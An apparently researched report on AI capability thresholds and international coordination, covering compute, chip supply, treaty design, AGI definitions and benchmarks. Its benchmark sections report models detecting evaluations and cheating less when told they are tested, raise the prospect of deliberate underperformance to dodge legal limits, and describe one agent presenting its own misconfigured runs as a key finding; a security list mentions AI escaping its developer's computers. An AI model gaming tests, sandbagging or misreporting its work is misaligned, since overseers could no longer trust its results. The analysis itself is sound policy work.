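# What AI that outperforms humans on most measurable cognitive tasks would mean for international coordination

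## The systems, the companies and the ways states coordinate

Governments coordinate on artificial intelligence (AI) when they fit their policies to one another's by sharing findings, warning each other of accidents, agreeing on common rules or paying for joint projects. Most coordination so far concerns systems that outperform people at some tasks and fail at others. Coordination would be harder if AI crossed a broad capability threshold, the point at which it outperforms humans on most measurable cognitive tasks. States would then have to deal with each other, and with the companies that own the systems, over a technology that can do much of what their own experts do.

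Debates about that point constantly use two terms, artificial general intelligence (AGI) and artificial superintelligence (ASI). AGI is AI that matches humans across most or all cognitive tasks, and ASI is AI far better than humans at nearly all of them. Writers differ on where each begins. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) note that many AI labs, meaning the companies that train the most capable models, openly aim to surpass humans at all cognitive tasks. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, is a draft treaty from a research institute that wants governments to halt work on ASI.

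### How a frontier model is made

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. It is stored as hundreds of billions or trillions of numbers called weights, which determine how strongly the units of an artificial neural network act on one another. A training program sets the weights by repeatedly giving the network an example, measuring the error in its output, and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce that error.

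The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, divides AI development into stages. Developers first collect and clean the data, most of it from the internet. In pre-training, they train the network on billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a "base model" with broad knowledge, which post-training then shapes for use. Developers reward outputs that people prefer or, in mathematics and programming, that a program can confirm as correct. Finally, the company adds other software, such as a chat window, web access, filters, and tools that let the model act as an agent. Since late 2024, labs have also improved results by letting a model compute for longer before it answers, so they need chips for running models as well as for training them.

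Progress in AI depends on compute, algorithms and data. Compute is the amount of calculation, measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The largest known training run, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such figures, is that of Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. Nvidia's H100, the chip that analysts use as a yardstick, is rated at roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second and might reach 40% of that in a training run, so a single H100 would need about 40,000 years to train Grok 4. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, belongs to xAI's successor SpaceXAI and has the capacity of about 1.5 million H100s. If the whole site worked only on that training run, it could finish in about ten days.

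Labs have increased the compute used to train frontier language models about fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in total, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. They used more chips at once, trained for longer and bought better chips. The cost has grown by about 3.5 times a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose evidence stops in December 2025, put the compute for one frontier training run at around $500 million and cited projections of $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation. Most labs no longer publish their compute figures, so outsiders estimate the size of recent runs from what they can learn about chips and training time.

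Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance, by a factor of two to six each year according to one estimate in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. At a factor of three, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take about 10²⁵ in two years. This matters for any rule that counts FLOP, because the same amount of compute can train a more capable model every year. Training data has also grown by about 2.5 times a year, and labs now add to it with "synthetic" text that other models generate.

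These inputs differ greatly in how easily a government can keep hold of them. An algorithm is an idea that a researcher can remember and take elsewhere. Data can be copied at almost no cost. Frontier training compute requires warehouses full of expensive machines that come from very few places.

### Why the chips are scarce

An advanced AI chip has three critical components: logic circuits that do the calculation, high-bandwidth memory that holds the data close by, and packaging that joins the two with very dense wiring. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) traces each component to a handful of suppliers. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the logic and does the packaging. SK Hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, and the American firm Micron make the memory. The leading American chip designers, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, depend on these suppliers to make their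 chips.

The supply chain is even more concentrated upstream. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC controls about 90% of the world's advanced chip fabrication. The Dutch company ASML has a monopoly on the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that chipmakers use to print the finest circuits. In October 2026, ASML told investors that it had sold all its output of these machines through 2028 (Sirois, 2026, *Chinese Competitors Aren't Eroding ASML's EUV Core Monopoly*).

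The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, but demand has grown faster, and the main bottleneck keeps moving. In late 2024 it was packaging. After TSMC expanded its packaging capacity, memory ran short. During 2025 the four American designers took more than 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory by value, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines. Advanced logic was easier to get in 2025, because AI chips used only about 12% of the supply and their designers could outbid phone and laptop makers. It is now becoming harder to get. In June 2026 TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that "customer demand has outstripped what we can supply" (Wang 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*).

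Money cannot fix the problem quickly either, since a one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build. Firms in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands can therefore each hold up the rest of the industry. The US government already uses this leverage through its export controls on China.

### Who makes the models

At the end of 2026, the strongest publicly available models are American. The American developers with the most resources are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. China's best-known labs include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models.

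The top American labs mostly keep their models' weights on their own servers and sell access, so they can watch how customers use a model, change it or switch it off. The leading Chinese labs more often release open-weight models, whose trained weights anyone can download, run and alter. This helps researchers, as well as firms and countries that could never afford to train such a model. But users can strip out the safeguards more easily than in a closed model, and nobody monitors what happens on a private machine. The developer also cannot recall the copies, so if a government persuades a lab to withdraw a model from its website, people who have already downloaded it can keep using it.

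In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days since a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score on a common index of test results. On 3 December 2026, the overall leader was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. By this measure, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's gap had been 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. The gap grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model.

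Other estimates are similar. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* cites a figure from the software organisation Mozilla, while Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns that China's lag may reach nine months. "Some months" is about as precise as the evidence allows. Test scores are also an imperfect guide to how useful a model is in real work.

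All of these comparisons cover only publicly available models. Labs have stronger models that they have not released, because they train, test and often use a model internally before they sell it. In July 2025, for instance, OpenAI reached gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems with an experimental model that no customer could use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that outsiders know little about such internal systems. This is true of governments as well as researchers.

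Copying narrows the gap between leaders and followers. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. This costs far less than developing the same abilities from scratch, and it can work even when the teacher's weights are secret. Distillation cannot advance the frontier, because it needs a better model to copy.

The labs do not own most of the world's AI chips either. OpenAI used perhaps 10% to 15% of working AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, and the five big American developers together probably used less than half. Chips scattered over several sites are harder to use for one large training run, though engineers are getting better at dividing the work between sites.

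### From sharing information to joint ownership

The ways states coordinate differ mainly in how much freedom each government gives up. Governments give up the least when they exchange information. National weather services, for example, send each other observations around the clock through the World Meteorological Organization, giving up a little secrecy in return for better forecasts. They kept doing so during the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow each hosted one of the system's world centres.

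Reporting an incident is harder for a government, because it must speak up when it would most like to keep quiet. In April 1986 the Soviet authorities announced the Chernobyl accident only after monitors at a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. By September governments had adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which requires a state to tell others about a release that could cross its borders and affect their safety. The convention does not restrict how states run their reactors.

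Shared standards affect how states regulate activities at home. Members of the International Civil Aviation Organization agree on common requirements for pilots' licences, aircraft and air traffic control. A state may depart from a standard if it notifies the organisation, but other countries can then refuse to recognise its certificates, which can prevent its airlines from landing there.

Under a binding limit, states give up an option or cap it. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It created no inspectorate, so members largely have to trust each other to comply. Under an inspected limit, inspectors check compliance. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, commits states without nuclear weapons not to acquire them, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency count and measure those states'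 nuclear material. The inspected state has to let foreigners into some of its most sensitive buildings.

Joint ownership is the closest form of coordination, because states stop running separate projects and build one together. The usual example is CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Its member states fund it jointly and govern it through a council in which each has one vote, so no member alone decides what the laboratory does.

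States can use several of these forms at once, as they do in nuclear energy. A formally stronger form doesn't necessarily have a larger effect. For example, aviation standards that nearly everyone follows have changed more behaviour than some bans.

### Promises without an enforcer

Inside a country, a company that breaks a contract can be taken to court, and the police can help enforce the ruling. States have no comparable authority above them. The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute between two states only if both have accepted its authority. The United Nations Security Council can order sanctions or authorise force, but any of its five permanent members can veto the decision. The United States and China, where most frontier AI development takes place, are both permanent members.

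A promise between states therefore lasts only as long as the parties have their own reasons to keep it. Sometimes self-interest is enough. No country gains by using its own radio procedures for aircraft, so states mostly follow the shared ones without being forced to. Agreements are harder to keep when each party wants everyone to hold back but would prefer to be the only exception. Scher and colleagues argue that developers who fear ASI and race towards it anyway are caught in a collective action problem of this kind, because a developer that stops alone is worse off while the others carry on.

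Reputation and monitoring can make cheating less attractive. Suppose that a state gains *g* per year by cheating until others find out after *T* years, and that it then loses *L* through sanctions, retaliation and distrust in later negotiations. In this simple model, the state benefits from cheating if *g* × *T* is larger than *L*. *L* is larger for a state that cares about its reputation or has many other dealings with the same partners. Inspectors, satellites and spies make *T* smaller. The model's weak point is that a cheat might gain so large a lead within *T* years that nobody can punish it afterwards. *L* then shrinks towards zero, and only very fast detection helps.

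The two weapons treaties show that inspections can expose cheating early, but that early detection doesn't guarantee the cheating will stop. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly ran a vast biological weapons programme, which Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged in 1992. Because the convention had no inspectors, *T* stretched to well over a decade. In North Korea, inspectors caught the problem early, finding in 1992 that the country's account of its plutonium did not match their samples. Other governments then spent years on threats, offers and negotiations, but North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

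## What the threshold means and whether anyone could tell it was crossed

An agreement about very capable AI would need something inspectors could check, as they could sample plutonium in North Korea. But "outperforms humans on most measurable cognitive tasks" is much vaguer than a few kilograms of plutonium. Two governments could sign a text containing those words, test the same model, and honestly disagree about whether it had crossed the threshold.

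### What the words leave open

In most fields, whether AI outperforms humans depends on which humans it is compared with. Chess is an exception, because the best programs beat everybody. Two Google DeepMind papers that share three authors use different comparison groups. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing AI with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) compares it only with adults who have the skill in question. A system that translates Japanese badly would beat nearly everyone in the first group but hardly anyone in the second.

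The AI could also be compared with the best person alive, or with a team. The result depends on what tools the people may use. If doctors or programmers work with AI help, their performance improves whenever the AI does, so the threshold keeps rising. Some definitions avoid this by using human performance at a fixed past date.

Cost and speed matter too. An AI that beats professionals at a hundred times their price might be worth using to break a military code or develop a new drug, but it wouldn't replace an accountant. Developers are improving both. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of ordinary computer work, at roughly 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes.

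Whether AI outperforms humans on "most" tasks depends on which tasks are listed, and testers disagree about the list. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark of 206 tasks in eleven fields, including chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading. They left out government and real estate because they want to track the fields where frontier models will matter most. They think fields shouldn't be chosen by their share of the economy or from O*NET, the US catalogue of occupations. They may be right for tracking the frontier, but a model could pass most of the tasks on one of these lists and still fail most of those on another.

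Comparing AI with humans only on measurable tasks favours AI, because these tend to be problems with checkable answers, which labs can most easily train models on. The comparison leaves out work whose quality becomes clear only after years, or on which competent judges disagree, such as choosing a line of research or deciding whether a negotiating partner will keep a promise. Governments do a good deal of this work.

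### Four definitions

Morris and colleagues rate an AI system by how well it performs and whether its abilities are narrow or general. An "Emerging" system performs as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "Competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" one the 90th and an "Exceptional" one the 99th, while a "Superhuman" one outperforms all humans. A general system is rated at a level only if it reaches that level on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills, though it need not control a robot.

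Morris and colleagues match most earlier ideas of AGI to their Competent level and ASI to their Superhuman level. They place OpenAI's definition of AGI, systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, at the Exceptional level. The broad capability threshold could therefore be at the Competent level or any level above it.

Their scheme has no list of tasks and no pass mark. They expected the required share to be very high but below 100%, and left the number to later research. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, replace the split between narrow and general with five grades. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), which compares the two schemes, the grades depend on how many tasks a system has mastered and how varied those tasks are.

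*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It measures those abilities by adapting the tests that psychologists use on people. The tests cover ten domains worth ten points each, and a score of 100 means AGI.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
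| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics. A later model could solve famous open problems without scoring higher on this scale, because the standard is an educated adult, not a mathematician. The scale also weights abilities equally, so a system that could never retain anything new might still score 90. Hendrycks and colleagues say that they measure human-level ability in a single mind and that their score doesn't directly predict automation.

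Governments helped develop only one of the well-known schemes. In 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, published *Introducing the OECD AI Capability Indicators*, which sets out nine scales with five levels each. Level 5 represents full human ability. The scales include language, problem solving, creativity, social interaction and two physical abilities, manipulation and robotic intelligence. The OECD's experts rated the best systems of late 2024 at level 2 or 3 on every scale. The indicators have no overall score, so a treaty that used them would have to specify which scales count and at what level.

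The fourth definition concerns jobs. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a Forecasting Research Institute survey of specialists and people with strong forecasting records, defined AGI as a commercially available system that could outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system had to do this on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, compared with 2025 human performance, and at no more than five times the cost of human labour. However, a footnote in the same post describes the milestone as beating the *top* human performance on the vast majority of such tasks, which is a higher standard.

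Whether current AI counts as AGI can depend on the definition used. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) applied several families of definition to the claim that current models are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim held up under a definition based only on performance, but failed under the psychological definition and under one based on how efficiently a system learns new skills. There wasn't enough evidence to decide under an economic definition. One person picked the definitions and did all the scoring, so the exact results deserve little weight. But the families plainly measure different things, and more test results won't reconcile them.

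### What the best models can and cannot do

AI performance has risen fastest in mathematics. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems whose answers a computer can check. When Epoch AI launched the set in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to the newsletter Latent Space. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the model also solved the one remaining problem that no AI had solved, and that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

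Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 may matter more for definitions of AGI. François Chollet, who defines intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills, created the ARC tests, which consist of puzzles that are easy for people and used to be hard for AI. In 2025 the best competition entry on an earlier version scored 24%, and anyone who rejected claims of AGI because of that score now needs another argument.

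Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) tested an AI system, MAI-DxO, and generalist physicians on simulated cases, which they worked through by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time and physicians with reference materials 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the system was right 80% of the time and the physicians 47%. The emergency comparison is probably fairer, since a large hospital would assign specialists to a case hard enough for the journal.

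Tests of AI persuasion can give very different results depending on how they are set up. Researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*). Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*) tested something closer to covert influence. For eight weeks, a chatbot quietly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Opinion moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single openly persuasive conversation. So AI may be superhuman at winning an argument but not much good at slowly shifting opinion, and a test of "persuasion" could measure either.

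AI models do less well on whole pieces of work. Epoch AI gave six models tasks that its own staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by hand against the standard it applies to employees. In the October 2026 round, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. That doesn't mean they were two-thirds of the way to doing the job, because their work on every task would have gone back for revision. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was studying.

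A month later, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that no model yet met the employee standard. Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. Both tended to reuse existing ideas and stop at a first attempt, and they had trouble picking out the important findings. The sample is small. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the October round had 11 tasks. The sample also comes from one unusual employer, whose staff were judging whether models could do their own jobs. Even so, the staff had already conceded one task to AI, dropping basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right first time.

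Other tests show similar results. The Remote Labor Index measures the share of real freelance projects that AI agents complete at least as well as a paid professional, according to human judges. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out, and Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8% (Center for AI Safety, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*). Many of the projects involve 3D models, video or audio, so the index probably understates how well models can do ordinary office work. In a test of simulated nine-hour workdays, Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of them, but 13 of the 18 models tested completed fewer than 20% (EconoTimes, *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays*, 2026).

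Judgement about research seems to be a particular weakness. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton had models choose the better of two AI safety proposals, for 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with 50% for chance and an estimated 77% for humans. Sarah Wang reran the test in November with newer models, and two scored near chance while GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. These are recent frontier models, and one belongs to a family that had just finished the hardest tier of FrontierMath.

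### Tasks come before jobs

Under Morris and colleagues' definition, the best models of late 2026 are plausibly Competent across most cognitive tasks and Expert or higher in several fields, but nobody can prove this without the missing task list. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) called Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI by a similar standard, which requires AI to be as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He pointed out that this definition excludes most actual jobs.

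On the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues, whether a model crosses the threshold depends on memory, vision and speed, where GPT-5 lost most of its points. Models have since improved at advanced mathematics and diagnosis, but that does little to settle the question. A chatbot can't reach the top of the OECD's scales overall, because two of the nine require a body. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition is the most clearly unmet. It requires a model to beat 90th-percentile professionals in *every* desk job, and no model is close to that if none can yet satisfy one small research group.

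Part of the gap arises because a threshold of "most tasks" depends on something like the AI's average performance, while "every occupation" depends on its performance in its weakest occupation. If an AI beat top professionals on 95% of the tasks in every desk job except law, where it beat them on 80%, it would have passed any test of "most tasks" long before, but it would still fail the job-based definition because of law. Jobs also combine tasks into sequences, so errors accumulate. If a project has twenty steps and an AI gets each one right 95% of the time, it will complete the whole project correctly about 36% of the time, assuming that the errors are independent and nobody catches them.

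AI could cross a threshold based on measurable tasks years before it crosses one based on whole jobs, and it has arguably already crossed an undemanding version of the first. A treaty with a task-based trigger might come into force while most offices still depended on people, and governments would be under pressure to dismiss the trigger as a false alarm. A treaty with a job-based trigger could remain inactive even while AI outperformed every expert in a few fields that matter a great deal to armies.

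### How much warning forecasts give

Specialists don't expect the job-based milestone soon. The Forecasting Research Institute polled its panel in April and May 2026, and the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. The median among superforecasters, people with an excellent record of forecasting geopolitical events, was 2047. Multiplying the experts' two percentages gives very roughly a one in five chance by 2039, which is high enough to justify government planning.

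These dates depend on how the threshold is defined. In *Six milestones for AI automation*, Cotra (2026) writes that someone who expects powerful AI within a few years can easily double or triple the median forecast by changing the definition. She gives the example of AI research, which could be called automated when a leading company could lose all its technical staff and slow down by less than 25%, or much earlier, when AI systems could make any progress at all by themselves.

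The record of recent forecasts suggests leaning towards earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd, who expects faster progress than most, had predicted 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of the year, and by his count they passed that in July.

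Something similar happened in the institute's own survey, which asked experts to forecast the longest software task that an AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by how long a human expert would need. Their median forecast was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos at 3.1 hours.

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent within about three years, instead predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write it, found that progress on its quantitative measures had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later revised to 75% (2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*). Forecasters also tend to revise their dates in the same direction at around the same time. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* shows that nearly everyone it tracked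 moved their date later during 2025, and everyone who changed it between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

This record is limited evidence about the 2050 date, because it covers only 18 months and much of it concerns benchmarks, where AI has advanced fastest. A forecaster could have been badly wrong about FrontierMath and still be right about lawyers. But Todd's rule of thumb is useful for planning. If company leaders say that something will happen in six months, he would expect it in six to 18 months. Governments that wait for a consensus of cautious forecasters may get no more notice than that, and most treaties take longer to negotiate.

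### Tests as legal triggers

If a diplomat had written "solves nearly all of FrontierMath Tier 4" into a draft treaty in July 2025, when that looked far off, she would have had 14 months to get the treaty signed and ratified before AI reached the threshold. After that, the test would have been useless for tracking further progress, since a model can't score above 100%.

Replacing outdated tests would create problems for a treaty. Morris and colleagues want a "living benchmark" with a procedure for agreeing on new tasks, which in a treaty would mean changing the threshold after states have signed. Burnell and colleagues want secret tasks, so that models can't have seen the answers in training, and an independent auditor for both the tasks and the results. A state would then have to accept restrictions on its most valuable industry because of a test it wasn't allowed to read. Burnell and colleagues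 also conclude that existing benchmarks can't reliably measure AI's cognitive abilities, with large gaps in attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge of its own thinking). Mantell and Stewart report that when Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks in October 2026, it verified one, found three flawed and lacked the information to judge the other four.

AI is harder to score once it does better work than the people marking it. A computer can check a formal proof, and a diagnosis eventually turns out right or wrong. Research proposals, however, are usually marked against expert opinion, as in *TASTE*, so a model with better judgement than the experts would lose marks whenever it was right and they were wrong. Such a test can show that a model is worse than its judges, but it can't easily show that the model has become better. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's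 Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) also describes a statistical problem, which is that a measure that tracks the real goal over the ordinary range may stop tracking it at extreme values. Exam scores are evidence of competence in humans because people who pass exams tend to have other abilities too. Nobody knows how far that holds for a machine that performs above the human range.

Models may also recognise that they are being tested. In tests covered in the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a check on whether it behaves as intended, in 96% of cases. This awareness need not change what a model does, but when Anthropic examined the model's internal workings during its own audits, it found that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice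 in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) criticises the company for giving little or no estimate of how the awareness had changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which models faced a task with a tempting shortcut. When the prompt included a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely moved, from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days, used a single environment, and concerns honesty rather than ability.

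Still, a model that behaves better when it detects a test could in principle also perform worse on one. Its developer might prefer that if a high score would bring legal limits. A lab could also lower a model's score by testing it with poor tools and instructions, since results depend heavily on both. This undermines Morris and colleagues' premise that one can show a system is *not* AGI just by finding ordinary tasks it can't do. With a legal trigger at stake, failure on a task might mean that the system can't do it or that someone wanted it to fail. High scores on well-guarded tests are better evidence because they are much harder to fake.

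### Who would announce it

Even with a perfect test, somebody has to declare the result. Aguilera Briones suggests auditing any definition of AGI by asking who wrote it, who gains from it, who may revise it, and who certifies and verifies the result. Most current arrangements do badly on this audit.

The labs have the best information and the most to gain or lose. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, said that AGI was here, according to Latent Space. Anthropic told investors in November that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated research. The US government adds to the confusion by now using "Super Intelligence" for AI in general.

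The Forecasting Research Institute has its panel vote on whether its milestone has been reached, which is a sensible way to settle a forecast but a weak basis for sanctions. A closer precedent is the October 2025 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, which requires an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it has reached AGI. Two companies with a shared interest in the deal could agree on a panel, but the United States and China would each worry about who sat on it, and a government that was ahead would have good reason to keep its best model from the examiners. Countries without frontier labs would be adopting a threshold set elsewhere that they had no means to contest or check, a problem Aguilera Briones calls a lack of "definitional sovereignty".

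### Why drafters count FLOP

Compute avoids several of these difficulties. It is a single number that a lab can estimate before training starts, so a rule can apply before the model exists. Using it doesn't require agreement on what intelligence is, and a model can't lower the figure by deliberately underperforming on tests. Because frontier training takes large numbers of scarce chips running for weeks, outsiders also have some chance of estimating the total even if the lab doesn't disclose it. These are among the reasons that legislators, and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, have used compute thresholds, which are legal limits or triggers set in FLOP.

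However, FLOP are only loosely related to what people worry about. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that algorithms improve two- to sixfold a year. At that rate, after three years a developer could stay within a fixed limit and train a model that would have needed between 8 and 216 times as much compute at the start. That range is too wide for anyone to sensibly schedule reductions in the limit in advance. A count of training FLOP also misses the gains from letting a model compute for longer when it answers, and from copying a stronger model by distillation. It also catches large models that turn out to be mediocre.

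The European Union's AI Act uses both compute and capability as triggers. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, but can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, including benchmark results, and can change the threshold as technology changes. Compute serves as an easy first filter, and people then argue about capability in the cases it catches.

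That works because the Commission has legal powers over companies that want to sell in Europe. Between rival states, no one has comparable authority to demand a model and test it. If a lab trains a model and keeps it for internal use, a foreign government may be able to roughly estimate the compute from chips, electricity and time, but it would have no way to test the model.

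## Why such systems would matter between states

A government that can't test another country's models may still have good reason to worry about them. The case for international coordination has four premises:

1. AI that outperforms people at most cognitive tasks gives its owners economic and military power.
2. Such AI can also do AI research, so whoever is ahead gets further ahead.
3. Some of the harms reach other countries.
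4. No country can protect itself from those harms alone.

A reader can accept some of these reasons and reject others. Someone who doubts that AI will ever decide the outcome of a war might still want governments to warn each other about AI accidents.

### From cognitive work to national power

Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, asked a US Senate subcommittee what the government would do if an AI company announced that its next model could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of human ones. Mitre is a vice-president at RAND, an American research organisation best known for its work on defence. He told the senators that AGI could create five problems:

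- It might give the first country to have it a decisive "wonder weapon", such as the ability to exploit an enemy's cyber defences so thoroughly that one surprise attack would succeed.
- It might change the military balance as armed forces adopt it at scale, for example by making troops and submarines easier or harder to hide.
- It might act as a "malicious mentor" that guides non-experts through the steps of making dangerous weapons.
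- It might become an independent actor in world affairs, for instance by breaking out of its developer's computers and operating across the internet.
- The race to build it might itself start a conflict.

The wonder weapon and the shift in the military balance concern national power, while the malicious mentor and the independent actor endanger everyone, including the country that built the AI.

Revenue is the clearest sign that cognitive ability is turning into economic power. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, then at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. He later put the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion a year by July 2026. That equals only about a third of 1% of US output, and many of the customers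 are abroad.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to transform economies over decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they separate progress in AI methods from the development of useful products, and both from diffusion, in which people and organisations slowly change how they work. Electric power barely raised factory productivity for nearly 40 years after the first power stations opened, because owners had to redesign their factories around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect even slower adoption where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine. If they are right, a better model changes little, because organisations can't yet make full use of the models they have.

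In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that the countries that gained most from past industrial revolutions were those that spread a general-purpose technology through the whole economy, even when others led in the newest industries. In the late nineteenth century, Germany dominated the chemical industry, but the United States trained more mechanical engineers, used machine tools across many industries, and overtook Britain. If AI follows this pattern, a country's supply of people who can put AI to work matters more than whether its labs are a few months early in building AI that outperforms humans on most measurable cognitive tasks.

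US economic figures for 2026 mostly support the sceptics so far. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour in nonfarm businesses grew 2.1% in the year to the third quarter, at the low end of the range of growth over the past two years. Companies are spending heavily on chips and data centres, but this shows only that they expect AI to be valuable, which is weaker evidence than a rise in productivity.

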